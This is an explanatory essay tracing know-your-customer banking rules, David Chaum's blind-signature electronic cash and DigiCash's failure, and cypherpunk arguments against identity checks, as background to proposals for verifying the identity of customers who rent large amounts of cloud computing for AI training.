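# From anonymous digital cash to identity checks on cloud computing customers

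## Identity checks, anonymous payment and rented computing

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, best known from banking, require a business to identify its customers before serving them, and often to monitor what they do afterwards. In the 1980s and 1990s, some cryptographers, along with privacy activists who called themselves cypherpunks, tried to build electronic money that people could spend without any bank or government learning who had paid. Since 2023, researchers concerned with the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed that companies renting out computing power should also have to identify customers before supplying the very large amounts used to train the most capable AI models.

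The proposals borrow openly from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes KYC as a standard that the banking sector developed, and recommends that the US government require something like it from cloud companies. It is harder to say whether the proposals are also linked to the people who fought the banks' rules. The two disputes are similar in that each concerns an intermediary (a bank or a cloud company) that can learn things about its customers that a government would like to know. But the bank rules are much broader, since they apply to anyone who opens an account, while Egan and Heim want a scheme that leaves most users of cloud computing alone.

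### What "know your customer" covers

The phrase covers four duties: collecting a customer's name and details, verifying them, monitoring the customer's behaviour, and reporting to the state. A law can impose any of these without the others. Opening a bank account in the United States involves all four.

*Subpart B—Programs*, in the US government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening the account. A US citizen gives a taxpayer number. A foreigner can instead give the number of a passport or another government document with a photograph. The bank writes its procedure down in a customer identification program (CIP) and keeps the customer's details until five years after the account closes.

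The bank then has to verify the customer's identity. Staff may look at a driver's licence or passport, or compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank inspectors, explains that a bank must confirm enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, but need not confirm every detail. The bank can verify the customer within a reasonable time after the account opens, so the customer may already be using the account during the check. If the check fails, the bank follows its own written procedure on when to restrict or close the account. The manual also explains that the CIP rule does not apply when someone cashes a check or buys a money order, because neither transaction opens an account.

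Monitoring lasts as long as the account does. The bank has to understand what the customer wants the account for, draw up a risk profile, and look out for transactions that do not fit it. If a teacher's account normally receives one salary payment a month and then starts taking in large daily transfers from abroad, the bank should notice. Over the years, the bank also learns where the customer shops and travels and whom they pay, which is a different kind of knowledge from a name and address.

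The last duty is to report suspicious transactions. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report any transaction of $5,000 or more that it suspects involves illegal funds, evades the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, within 30 days of detection, or 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report, and it must give the supporting documents to FinCEN or law enforcement agencies that ask for them.

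Company accounts need an extra step, because a company's name may not reveal who is behind it. Banks therefore also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reported on 17 November that FinCEN wants to make permanent an order from earlier in the year, which freed banks from collecting ownership details again whenever an existing customer opens another account. The same proposal would stop banks from relying on individual taxpayer identification numbers, which the US tax authority issues to people who cannot get a Social Security number. AI researchers took the bank rules as a model in 2023, and those rules are now moving towards less collection in some respects and stricter proof in others.

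Outside banking, the four duties are often separate. A bartender who looks at an identity card verifies a customer's age without recording it. A website that accepts whatever name a visitor types collects information without verifying it. "KYC for cloud computing" could mean any of these arrangements, and how much privacy customers lose depends heavily on which one is used.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and confidentiality

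A bank customer has some privacy, since the neighbours cannot look up the balance. This is confidentiality, where one party knows the name and keeps it from others. The designers of electronic cash wanted anonymity instead.

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013) gives a definition of anonymity that engineers use. A person is anonymous when an observer cannot pick them out from a group of others who look the same, called the anonymity set. Anonymity therefore depends on who is looking and what they already know. Someone who pays cash in a village shop is anonymous to the bank but known to the shopkeeper. A larger group also gives more protection, so a payer who could be any of a million customers is far better protected than one who could be any of three.

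Pseudonymity means acting under a stable false name, as a novelist does with a pen name. Readers can tell that one author wrote all the books without knowing who the author is. This lets the author build a reputation, but it also means that a single slip can connect the whole history to a real name. Cooper and colleagues note that a pseudonym protects its owner better when others can link less personal data to it and when the owner uses it in fewer settings.

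Confidentiality depends on whoever holds the customer's name. The holder may suffer a break-in, change its policy or receive a legal order, and a bank has a standing duty to report. If the customer is anonymous, there is no name to hand over. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) argue in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* that, leaving aside false information, the only general way to make anonymity possible is to collect less, because all correct personal data help to identify someone. A promise to guard a customer file carefully therefore doesn't address the concern of a person who objects to the file's existence.

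Cooper and colleagues point out that a service that only needs to know a customer's age does not need a real name or date of birth. An anonymous credential is a signed statement that lets the holder prove one fact, such as being over 18 or holding a licence, and keep the rest private. Cloud companies could in principle accept such proofs, but a government that wants to know who is training a model would still want the name.

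### Public keys and digital signatures

Electronic cash and anonymous credentials both depend on digital signatures. To make signatures, a person's software first generates a related pair of very large numbers, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anybody. The keys are designed so that nobody can work out the private key from the public key in any practical amount of time.

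To sign a message, the software combines the message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check that the matching private key made that signature for that exact message. The check fails if someone changes even one character of the message or copies the signature onto another message. In this respect a digital signature is stronger than one in ink, which looks the same on every document.

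A public key carries no name, so it can serve as a pseudonym. If the same key signs a hundred messages, a reader learns that they have a common source but not who it is. But if a passport office signs a statement that the key belongs to a certain citizen, everything the key signs can be linked to that citizen. Cryptography can therefore serve either side of the argument about identity checks, depending on what the signed statement contains and who can see it. A bank can also sign a number and promise to pay a dollar to whoever returns it, which makes the number a kind of coin. David Chaum invented the blind signature, which a bank makes without seeing the number it is signing, so that it cannot later recognise the coin and trace it to the customer who withdrew it.

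### What a cloud provider rents out

Cloud computing means using somebody else's computers over a network and paying for what one uses. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard US government definition, distinguishes three kinds of service. A customer can rent a finished application, such as web-based email, or a platform for running programs built with tools the provider supports. The customer can also rent processors, storage and networks and run any software on them. This third kind, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), is the one that matters for AI training.

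Two features in the definition bear on identity checks. First, customers can order machines automatically, without dealing with anyone at the provider, so there is no natural point at which someone would ask for a passport. Second, providers meter what each customer uses, normally because they charge for it. An IaaS company therefore already knows how much computing each account consumes, but it knows much less about the purpose because the customer chooses the software. In the terms used for banks, a cloud company routinely does some monitoring of quantity, whether or not it has verified a customer's name.

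### Training runs and compute thresholds

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the parameters, training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment, or token, with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The whole process is called a training run, and the arithmetic it uses is the run's compute.

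A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each parameter and each token, about two for making the prediction and four for working out the correction. (This holds for models that use all their parameters on every token, which many recent ones do not.) With one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the result is

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

A leading AI processor of 2023 could sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice. At that speed, one chip would need about 7,900 years to finish the run, and about 32,000 chips working together would need three months. Newer chips are faster and reduce these numbers, but developers have generally used the extra speed for larger runs. Ordinary processors would be far too slow, because AI chips get their speed from doing a great many simple multiplications at once. The chips also need fast connections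 because they constantly exchange results while they work, which makes it difficult to assemble the same capacity from machines scattered around the world. Egan and Heim argue that the expense makes it impractical for most developers to build their own data centers. This makes the companies that rent them out important.

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, in this case a rule that the provider would have to check the customer's identity. Egan and Heim favour a threshold in total operations, partly because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours to operations. On the figures above, one chip-hour is about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so 10²⁶ operations correspond to roughly 70 million chip-hours. The conversion is rough because a bill does not record how hard the chips were working. It also does not record whether the customer was training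 a new model or running an old one for its users. A customer could also divide a run's work among several accounts or providers, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government.

Rule-makers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do, but the relation between the two shifts as training methods improve. US rules have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold since 2023. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the web forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a statement by the AI developer Anthropic that most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than that, and many used considerably less. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement as worded would still be true if the strongest models had used more. Even so, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed most of one leading developer's releases that year. Egan and Heim had foreseen the general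 problem and asked for the government to reassess the threshold periodically. But each time a government lowers the threshold, the checks cover more customers whose work poses no particular danger, and the claim that they affect only a handful of companies gets weaker.

Most of the rules at issue are American, and so is most of the hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, put the US share of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022 at 72 percent, against about 10 percent for China. They also found that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months.

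### The cases from 1982 to November 2026

- 1982: Chaum presents a scheme for electronic payments that a bank cannot trace.
- 1992: The cypherpunks start their mailing list in California.
- 1998: DigiCash, the company Chaum founded to sell electronic cash, files for bankruptcy.
- 1999: US regulators withdraw a proposed "know your customer" rule for banks after a flood of objections from the public.
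- 2003: Banks begin to operate customer identification programs, which Congress required after the attacks of 11 September 2001.
- 2007: US prosecutors charge the operators of e-gold, an online currency backed by gold. Identity rules later reach cryptocurrency exchanges and, under a law of 2025, the issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency.
- October 2023: Egan and Heim publish their proposal for cloud providers.
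- January 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, proposes that US providers of IaaS identify their foreign customers.
- November 2026: BIS (2026) releases a rule on remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on 19 November, and as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

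## David Chaum's electronic cash and the company DigiCash

David Chaum, an American cryptographer, began publishing on electronic payment in the early 1980s, when banks and shops were moving their paper records onto computers. In *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (Chaum, 1983), the printed version of a 1982 paper, he warned that the design of the new systems could affect personal privacy and the criminal use of money. He thought a good design should address both concerns, so his electronic cash hides only some information from the bank.

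### The fear of a "dossier society"

Most payments by card or cheque leave a record of when someone paid, how much and to whom. One record reveals little, but a person who pays for travel, subscriptions, donations and entertainment from the same account leaves a trail. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) expected this trail to grow as pay television, electricity meters and toll-road sensors began to bill people by computer. He feared a "dossier society", in which computers could infer people's habits, whereabouts and associates from ordinary shopping. He also thought that people who could not tell who might see their records would start to change their behaviour, even if nobody misused the data.

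Organisations can link their records because they all identify a customer by the same number, or by the same name and date of birth. Chaum's 1992 *Scientific American* article, *Achieving Electronic Privacy*, gave examples of the harm. The US tax authority had tried to use income estimates from mailing-list companies to choose people for audit, and murderers had found their victims through government address records. The magazine profile *E-Money (That's What I Want)* describes him pointing out a square where the Nazis had rounded up Jews for deportation, so he clearly had states in mind as well as companies.

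Chaum accepted that organisations had reasons to keep records, since everybody ends up paying for bad cheques and false insurance claims. But he thought the obvious remedy, a national identity card linked to shared databases, would make the privacy problem worse. He proposed that each person use a different pseudonym with every organisation. A pocket computer that the person owned and could reprogram would create and store the pseudonyms. A bank and a library would know the same person by different numbers, so they could not match their files by number. Payments would still connect the files unless a bank could guarantee money without being able to recognise it later.

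### The blind signature, step by step

Chaum explained his solution by comparing it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The customer writes a random number on a slip, seals it in the envelope and takes it to the bank. The bank deducts a dollar from the customer's account and stamps the outside, and the carbon copies the stamp onto the slip. The customer later takes out the slip and spends it. When the shop deposits the slip, the bank recognises its own stamp, but it has stamped many envelopes and doesn't know which one held this slip.

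In the digital version, arithmetic does the work of the envelope. Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1990), in *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, set out the steps using RSA, a signature method named after its inventors Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. The bank multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number n. It publishes n together with another number, e, and keeps a number d as its private key. All the arithmetic is "modulo n", which means that only the remainder after dividing by n counts. The bank chooses e and d so that raising a number to both powers, in either order, gives back the original number:

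(mᵉ)ᵈ = (mᵈ)ᵉ = m (mod n)

Anyone who could split n into its two primes could work out d, so real systems use an n that is hundreds of digits long. A toy version with the primes 5 and 11 has n = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. A customer named Alice withdraws and spends a dollar as follows.

1. Alice's software picks two random numbers, a coin number m = 7 and a blinding factor r = 3.
2. It multiplies the coin number by r³. This gives 7 × 27 = 189, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 55. Alice sends 24 to the bank.
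3. The bank takes a dollar from her account and signs 24 with its private key. The result is 24²⁷ mod 55 = 29, which it sends back.
4. Her software divides 29 by the blinding factor. In this arithmetic, that means finding the number that gives 29 when multiplied by 3. The answer is 28, because 3 × 28 = 84 = 55 + 29.
5. Alice pays a shop with the pair (7, 28). The shop checks the signature with the bank's public key: 28³ mod 55 = 7, so the coin is good.

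The blinding factor drops out because the bank's private key undoes the power of 3 that Alice applied to it:

(m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × rᵉᵈ = mᵈ × r (mod n)

The bank has therefore returned mᵈ, a valid signature on the coin, multiplied by a number that only Alice knows. She divides by that number and keeps the signature.

Now suppose that the bank wants to find out where Alice spent her dollar. It has a record that she asked it to sign 24. Over the following week, shops deposit coins numbered 7, 2 and 8. Each of them could be hers:

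| Coin deposited | Blinding factor that fits | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 7 × 3³ = 189 = 3 × 55 + 24 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 × 23³ = 24,334 = 442 × 55 + 24 |
| 8 | 42 | 8 × 42³ = 592,704 = 10,776 × 55 + 24 |

Every possible coin (excluding multiples of 5 and 11, which the scheme cannot use) has exactly one blinding factor that would have turned it into 24. Alice's software chose its factor at random, so all the matches are equally likely, and the bank learns nothing by comparing the numbers, however powerful its computers are. Chaum calls this protection unconditional. Someone who found a practical way to break RSA could counterfeit coins, but still could not use the blinded numbers to discover who had spent the old ones.

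In the toy version, anyone can forge a coin without going to the bank by picking a number such as 2, cubing it to get 8, and presenting 8 as a coin with 2 as its signature. To prevent this, Chaum's 1985 design accepts only coin numbers whose second half repeats the first, a pattern a forger would almost never hit by chance. Another design, by Chaum and colleagues, has the bank sign the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A forger who starts from a signature therefore cannot find a coin number to match it.

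Because the bank signs each coin without seeing it, it cannot write a value on the coin. Instead, it uses a separate key for each denomination, such as one for one-dollar coins and another for five-dollar coins. Alice's anonymity set consists of everyone who has withdrawn coins of that denomination and might still hold them. If she withdraws an unusual sum and a shop deposits exactly that sum a minute later, the bank can guess that she was the payer. Chaum proposed that customers withdraw coins in advance and hold them for a while. The network connection can also identify the payer, and he designed a separate system for sending messages whose origin nobody could trace.

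### Catching a coin that someone spends twice

A coin made of numbers is easy to copy. The simplest defence is for the shop to send each coin to the bank before handing over the goods. The bank checks the signature and refuses the coin if its number is on the list of coins it has already accepted. Expiry dates keep the list from growing forever. This online check stops double spending without identifying anyone, because the bank only needs to know whether it has seen the number before.

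In the 1980s, it was expensive for a shop to call the bank about every small purchase, such as a newspaper. Chaum and colleagues designed a coin that a shop could accept offline and deposit later. The coin hides the customer's account number by splitting it into two pieces. Suppose a customer, Alice, has the account number 1011 in binary. Her software picks a random string, say 0110, as the first piece. It then compares the two digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, to get the second piece, 1101. Someone who sees only one piece learns nothing about the account, but anyone who has both can compare them in the same way to recover 1011.

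Each coin contains many such pairs, made with different random strings and locked by a one-way function, so that Alice can open a piece later but cannot change it. When she pays, the shop sends a random sequence of zeros and ones, which determines whether she opens the left or the right piece of each pair. The shop passes her answers to the bank along with the coin. If she spends the coin once, the bank holds only one piece of every pair and cannot work out her account number. If she spends it again, another shop sends another random sequence. With 20 pairs, the chance that both sequences are identical is about one in a million. Wherever they differ, the bank gets both pieces of the pair and can read her account number.

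The bank must also make sure that Alice put her real account number into the coin, even though it cannot see the number. She therefore submits more blinded pairs than the coin needs, for example 40. The bank chooses 20 at random and makes her open them completely. If those are correct, it signs the remaining 20 as one coin. A customer who falsified exactly 20 pairs would succeed only if the bank happened to choose the 20 honest ones, a chance of about one in 138 billion. If she falsified fewer, some honest pairs would remain in the coin and could still expose her.

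The basic scheme had gaps, some of which Chaum and colleagues pointed out. Alice could conspire with a second shopkeeper, who would send the bank an exact copy of the first shop's record. The bank would then know that one of the shops was lying but would have no second set of answers to combine. To prevent this, Chaum and colleagues proposed giving every shop its own fixed sequence, different enough from all the others. The bank could also frame an innocent customer, since it knew her account number. They therefore added random numbers that she signed at withdrawal and that the bank could learn only if she spent twice. They left formal security proofs as an open problem. Their caution was justified, because Pfitzmann and Waidner showed in *How to Break and Repair a "Provably Secure" Untraceable Payment System* how to completely break the untraceability of another scheme from the same 1988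 conference.

Even a sound offline scheme detects double spending only afterwards, when the cheat may have spent a coin many times and disappeared. By 1992 Chaum was proposing to put a tamper-resistant chip, which he called an observer, inside the customer's device. The chip would approve each coin only once, and the device would control everything the chip sent out so that the chip could not leak the customer's identity. If a criminal broke into the chip, the bank could still use the scheme's mathematics to trace the double spending.

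Offline ecash thus reveals a user's name under one condition, which everyone knows in advance. This does not require a bank employee to suspect anyone or a court to issue an order. A bank that reports suspicious transactions, by contrast, must first monitor everyone's payments.

### What the bank still sees

Ecash hides who paid but not who received the money. A shop has to deposit the coins it takes so the bank can confirm that nobody has spent them before, and the bank records the deposit in the shop's account. The bank also knows how much each customer withdraws, but it cannot link a withdrawal to a deposit.

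Ecash did not remove the identity check for new customers either. *Detecting Double Spending*, the programmer Hal Finney's explanation of the offline scheme, begins with a customer showing identification to open an account. Of the bank's duties described earlier, ecash left collection and verification unchanged but limited monitoring. A bank could still notice that a teacher had started to deposit large sums every day, but it could not see who had paid her or, once she had withdrawn the money as coins, where she spent it.

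Chaum used this one-sidedness to argue that ecash would be worse for criminals than banknotes. Alice's software keeps the number of every coin she spends. If she gives the number to the bank, the bank can look up which account it credited. Chaum called this "one way" privacy at a July 1995 hearing of the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, recorded in *The Future of Money* (1995). An extortionist, a black-market seller or someone who takes a bribe can never be sure that the payer will not expose them. He said ecash was "considerably less dangerous to society than automatic teller machines", which hand out paper money that can change hands repeatedly without a record. When a *New York Times* reporter raised the possibility of tax evasion in 1994, Chaum called it "malicious slander" because the bank would have records of transfers and deposits, according to an extract kept by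 Elon University.

The argument is strong when the payer is a victim who wants to complain, but weaker when both sides want secrecy, as with most bribes and illegal sales. The bank still records the seller's deposits, but it cannot distinguish them from an honest shop's takings unless a buyer, perhaps an undercover police officer, cooperates. For tax, the argument works as long as the authorities can see the accounts and people cannot use the coins they receive without depositing them.

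In a reply to the testimony on the cypherpunks' mailing list, Finney (1995) attacked that last condition, pointing out that tracing the recipient only works if people must identify themselves when they deposit money. If anyone offered to swap used coins for fresh ones without asking for a name, the recipient would be as well hidden as the payer. Finney expected users to want such a service and thought Chaum was wrong to say that it would not or should not exist. Chaum's case about crime therefore relied heavily on identified bank accounts, which his cryptography did not provide.

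Extortion was also a harder case than Chaum allowed. A kidnapper could choose a coin number and a blinding factor, then order the victim's family to have the bank sign the blinded result. After receiving the signed number, the kidnapper could remove the blinding and have a coin whose number the family never saw, leaving them with nothing to give the police. Von Solms and Naccache concluded in *On Blind Signatures and Perfect Crimes* that blind signatures protect people from being watched by "big brother" but may take away another kind of protection. Chaum's 1985 article contains the same procedure for a benign purpose. An employee blinds a note and gives it to the employer, who has the bank sign it, so that the employer cannot trace the account into which the wages go. The design can hide either the payer or the recipient, depending on who chooses the blinding factor. Finney described a defence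 in which customers obtain their blinded tokens years in advance and later only have the bank turn them into money, which would prevent a criminal from imposing new ones under threat.

### Proving a fact under different names

If people use a different pseudonym with every organisation, they can't use their record with one to prove something to another. For example, a university knows that one pseudonym has earned a degree, but an employer knows the same person under a different pseudonym. Chaum solved this with what cryptographers now call anonymous credentials, which a person can move from one pseudonym to another.

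Chaum again explained the idea with envelopes, this time with windows. Alice writes all her pseudonyms on a slip and puts it in a carbon-lined envelope whose window shows only the pseudonym the university knows. The university stamps a pattern meaning "has a degree" across the whole envelope, and the carbon copies it beside every pseudonym on the slip. For the employer, Alice moves the slip to an envelope whose window shows a different pseudonym with part of the same pattern next to it. The employer sees that she has a degree but learns none of her other pseudonyms.

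The arithmetic is close to that of a coin, and the same toy numbers illustrate it. Alice has a hidden personal number, 7. With the university she uses the blinding factor 3, so her pseudonym there is 7 × 3³, which is 24 modulo 55. With the employer she uses the factor 4, so her pseudonym is 7 × 4³, which is 8. The university signs 24 with its key for degrees and returns 29. Alice's software divides by 3 to get 28, then multiplies by 4 to get 112, which is 2 modulo 55. She shows the employer 2, and the employer checks that 2³ = 8, her pseudonym. The university has seen 24 and 29, and the employer has seen 8 and 2. Even if they pool their files, they cannot tell from these numbers that they are dealing with the same person. The protection depends on other people having the same degree, since a credential that only one person holds would identify its owner.

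Someone could cheat by inventing pseudonyms, or by keeping several slips and using a clean one after misbehaving under another. Chaum therefore included an organisation that certifies each person once. It might take a thumbprint, compare it with those on file, and sign only one slip for each print. So Chaum's anonymous system also includes a rather intrusive identity check. But the certifying organisation cannot connect the thumbprints to anything people later do, and the organisations that deal with people never see them.

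Alice can also choose how much to reveal. She can turn a statement of her exact income into one that gives only a range, or prove that she meets one of several conditions without revealing which. To borrow money, she gets a credential worth $100 of credit from a credit agency and uses it at a shop. When she repays, the shop gives her another credential that she must return to the agency within a year. If she doesn't, the agency assumes that she has defaulted and can refuse her more credit, without learning which shop she used or what name she used there.

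The technology of the time could not fully support these designs. By 1992 Chaum acknowledged that practical methods relying on cryptography alone could answer only fairly simple questions, and he suggested using the observer chip for the rest. His company, DigiCash, concentrated on payments.

### DigiCash, from office coffee machines to a St. Louis bank

Chaum joined CWI, the Dutch national research centre for mathematics and computer science in Amsterdam, in 1984. According to Next! Magazine's *How DigiCash Blew Everything* (1999), a Dutch article that relies largely on former employees, DigiCash grew out of a commission from the public works department, which was considering automatic road tolls. The department shelved the system and kept to number-plate recognition, but Chaum decided to sell the technology elsewhere. The magazine dates the founding to 21 April 1990, while other accounts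 give 1989.

DigiCash first made smart cards for closed settings. It equipped copiers, fax machines, cafeteria tills and coffee machines in two Amsterdam office buildings to accept digital notes. It then developed ecash software that let people pay over the internet from personal computers. In July 1995, Chaum testified to the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that tens of thousands of people were trying the software with play money.

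Far fewer people used ecash with real dollars. American Banker's *Digicash Eager to Reap Latent Ecash Harvest* reported in 1997 that Mark Twain Bank of St. Louis was the only US bank to issue it. Mercantile Bancorp continued the programme on a small scale after acquiring the bank. The trial signed up some 5,000 customers in about three years, and their accounts held roughly $100,000 in total, an average of $20 each. Michael Nash, who took over from Chaum as chief executive in 1997, admitted that there were "still not a huge number of customers and merchants". DigiCash had also licensed the system to banks abroad, including Deutsche Bank, Bank Austria, Den Norske Bank and Advance Bank of Australia.

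New investors funded DigiCash in 1997 and moved its headquarters to California. DigiCash filed for bankruptcy protection in November 1998. A new company, eCash Technologies, bought its assets for $8 million in August 1999, according to American Banker's *Digital Cash Pioneer Promoting Universal Card Payments System*.

### Why ecash failed

Former employees mostly blamed Chaum. Raymond Stofberg, who ran the company's finances until 1996, told Next! Magazine that Chaum had refused to sign an investment deal with the Dutch bank ING on the day it was due to be signed, and that he had asked Visa for $75 million when it offered to invest $40 million. The magazine also reported that Microsoft wanted to include ecash in every copy of Windows 95, and repeated a rumour that Chaum had rejected a $100 million offer because he wanted a dollar or two for each copy. In March 1996 a group of senior employees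 told Chaum that they would leave if he didn't.

This account deserves some caution because it comes largely from people who had fallen out with Chaum, several of them anonymous, and the magazine had no reply from him. But it has some independent support from Nicholas Negroponte, who invested in DigiCash and chaired its board. He told American Banker in 1997 that DigiCash had always had the best technology "but was the worst company".

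Others thought there was too little demand. Wayner (1998), in *Electronic Cash for the Net Fails to Catch On*, reported that consumers saw little point in ecash because few shops accepted it, and that shops did not sign up because few customers asked for it. Credit cards did not have this problem. Amazon promised to cover the $50 that a customer might otherwise lose to card fraud, and about four fifths of customers at the music shop CDNow were willing to type their card numbers into its website. Ecash was better suited than cards to payments of a few cents, but there was little on the web to buy at that price. Its privacy was also of limited use to customers ordering books by post, who had to give the shop an address anyway.

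The fate of DigiCash's competitors makes the market explanation more convincing. First Virtual closed its payment system in August 1998, and CyberCash earned most of its revenue from processing card payments. Chaum managed neither company, and CyberCash's chairman had told Congress that its technology authenticated the consumer, the merchant and the bank, so a system could fail without being anonymous. Management may still have mattered at one point. If the story about Microsoft is true, a deal would have put ecash on millions of computers, which might have persuaded shops to accept it.

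### Whether identity law played a part

None of these accounts names identity law as a cause. In an interview after the bankruptcy, Jens-Ingo Brodesser asked Chaum whether national banks had been hostile. Chaum replied that DigiCash had not experienced "any overt problems", but that one could never be sure what was going on in the banking world. *FM Interviews* also records the view that consumers had hardly begun to shop online when the company was trying to grow.

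Ecash also raised few legal problems. Its customers had accounts at ordinary banks, which could ask them for identification like any other customer, and US banks did not have to run customer identification programs until five years after DigiCash went bankrupt. Nash described the product as "user anonymity on an audited system" and told American Banker that regulators in continental Europe valued both qualities. He added that the Mark Twain trial had helped the company educate regulators.

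Officials and competitors had nevertheless noticed the issue. At the 1995 hearing, the head of a large cash-machine network told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that payments must not become so anonymous that governments could no longer tax them. The Roanoke Times reported that Visa and MasterCard were developing cards that, unlike Chaum's, would leave a trail to help investigate tax evasion and money laundering. Some banks may have avoided ecash because they expected trouble later, but there is no direct evidence of this. Ecash had about 5,000 American customers, too few to force US regulators to decide how much anonymity they would tolerate.

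## The cypherpunk case against identity rules

Some of Chaum's readers did not want to leave that decision to regulators. The most committed were the cypherpunks, who held their founding meeting in September 1992. There, Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, read out a short text from 1988 that he soon posted to the group's mailing list as *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992). In it, he predicted that people would do business over networks without ever learning each other's legal names. Eric Hughes, another founder, wrote *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in March 1993. Around the same time, Hal Finney explained Chaum's work to non-specialists in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*. May then collected the group's debates in *The Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994), a very long set of questions and answers.

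The cypherpunks also fought US limits on encryption software and its export, which was a separate dispute. Their case against identified payment was that people need to be able to pay without giving a name, because organisations will misuse any records that exist. They argued that laws would not prevent this misuse but cryptography could, whether or not governments agreed. Hughes made all these points in his manifesto, and the others supplied most of the detail.

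### Paying without giving a name

Hughes distinguished privacy, the power to choose whom to tell, from secrecy, which means wanting nobody to know. He concluded that each party to a transaction should learn only what the transaction requires. Someone who sells a magazine for cash does not need the buyer's name, and an email company only needs to know where to deliver a message and how much to charge. If the payment system discloses the buyer's name automatically, the buyer cannot choose whether to reveal it. Hughes therefore thought privacy required anonymous payment, although people could still identify themselves with a digital signature when they wanted.

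Some identity checks pass this test, such as a lender's, because a bank that lends money needs to know who owes it. But May argued that a bank could issue ecash without knowing its customers, and compared the system to money in a station locker. The first person to arrive with the right number takes the money, and anyone who comes later finds the locker empty. If the bank checks every coin at the moment of payment, it cannot lose money to a double spender, so it has no reason to find and prosecute one. May pointed out that Swiss banks already opened some accounts to anyone who presented the right number. On this view, a know-your-customer rule makes a bank collect names for the state that the bank itself doesn't need.

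Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technologist, was unconvinced. He said in *E-Money (That's What I Want)* that traceable payment was often useful, for example for business expenses, and that choosing it did not mean letting the neighbours see his transactions. Niels Ferguson, a cryptographer at DigiCash, often heard people say they did not mind being traceable, and he would ask whether they would mind a private investigator following them all day. Anyone who could see all their payments, down to each cup of coffee and phone call, would have no need for an investigator. Ferguson explained why a complete record is intrusive, but Myhrvold was asking only for confidentiality. Whether confidentiality is enough depends on what happens to the record later.

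### What happens to the records

Finney thought the kind of record-keeping Chaum had warned about was already under way. Phone companies used their call logs for marketing, banks kept photocopies of cheques, and new "matching" techniques could combine files from different databases. Hughes expected organisations to pass on what they knew about people because doing so was to the organisations' advantage.

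*E-Money (That's What I Want)*, for example, quotes a 1994 speech by Coleta Brueck, a project manager at the US tax authority. She described a plan to work out people's taxes for them from the records of employers, banks, credit cards and the motor vehicle department. Other agencies, states and cities would also receive the information. Brueck assumed that Americans would be grateful to be spared the paperwork, and many might have been. Myhrvold likewise said that companies kept records for ordinary reasons rather than as part of a Big Brother plot.

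May's answer allowed that everyone might start with good intentions. He imagined parents who install ceiling cameras to watch their children. The manufacturer adds a link to a central office so that a security company can guard the house during holidays. Both decisions are sensible, but a later government could make the link compulsory to catch child molesters or marijuana growers. May was writing about key escrow, a scheme for storing copies of people's encryption keys where the authorities could get them, but his argument applies equally to a bank's customer files. Because the argument is only a prediction, Brueck's plan is better evidence. It shows officials preparing to use card records for a purpose unrelated to why the card companies kept them.

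### Why they did not rely on privacy laws

Finney considered and rejected a law against using information for anything other than its original purpose. He thought the government could hardly enforce such a law, because information is so easy to collect and use, and would exempt itself anyway. He doubted the tax authority would happily give up matching. He also objected to restricting what private individuals do with information they have. Hughes put this last point in terms of free speech, which he valued even more than privacy. He argued that both parties to a deal remember it and have a right to talk about it, so the only reliable protection is to reveal very little.

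May's own complaints suggest that privacy laws worked better than this. He objected to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law that stops lenders from using most credit records more than seven years old. To get around it, he proposed "data havens", foreign or untraceable databases that would keep old bankruptcies, divorce settlements and private investigators' reports indefinitely. Lenders would not have needed such databases if the law had failed to restrain them. The proposal also used cryptography against the people Finney wanted to protect, because an untraceable payment can hide someone buying a stranger's file as well as someone buying a magazine.

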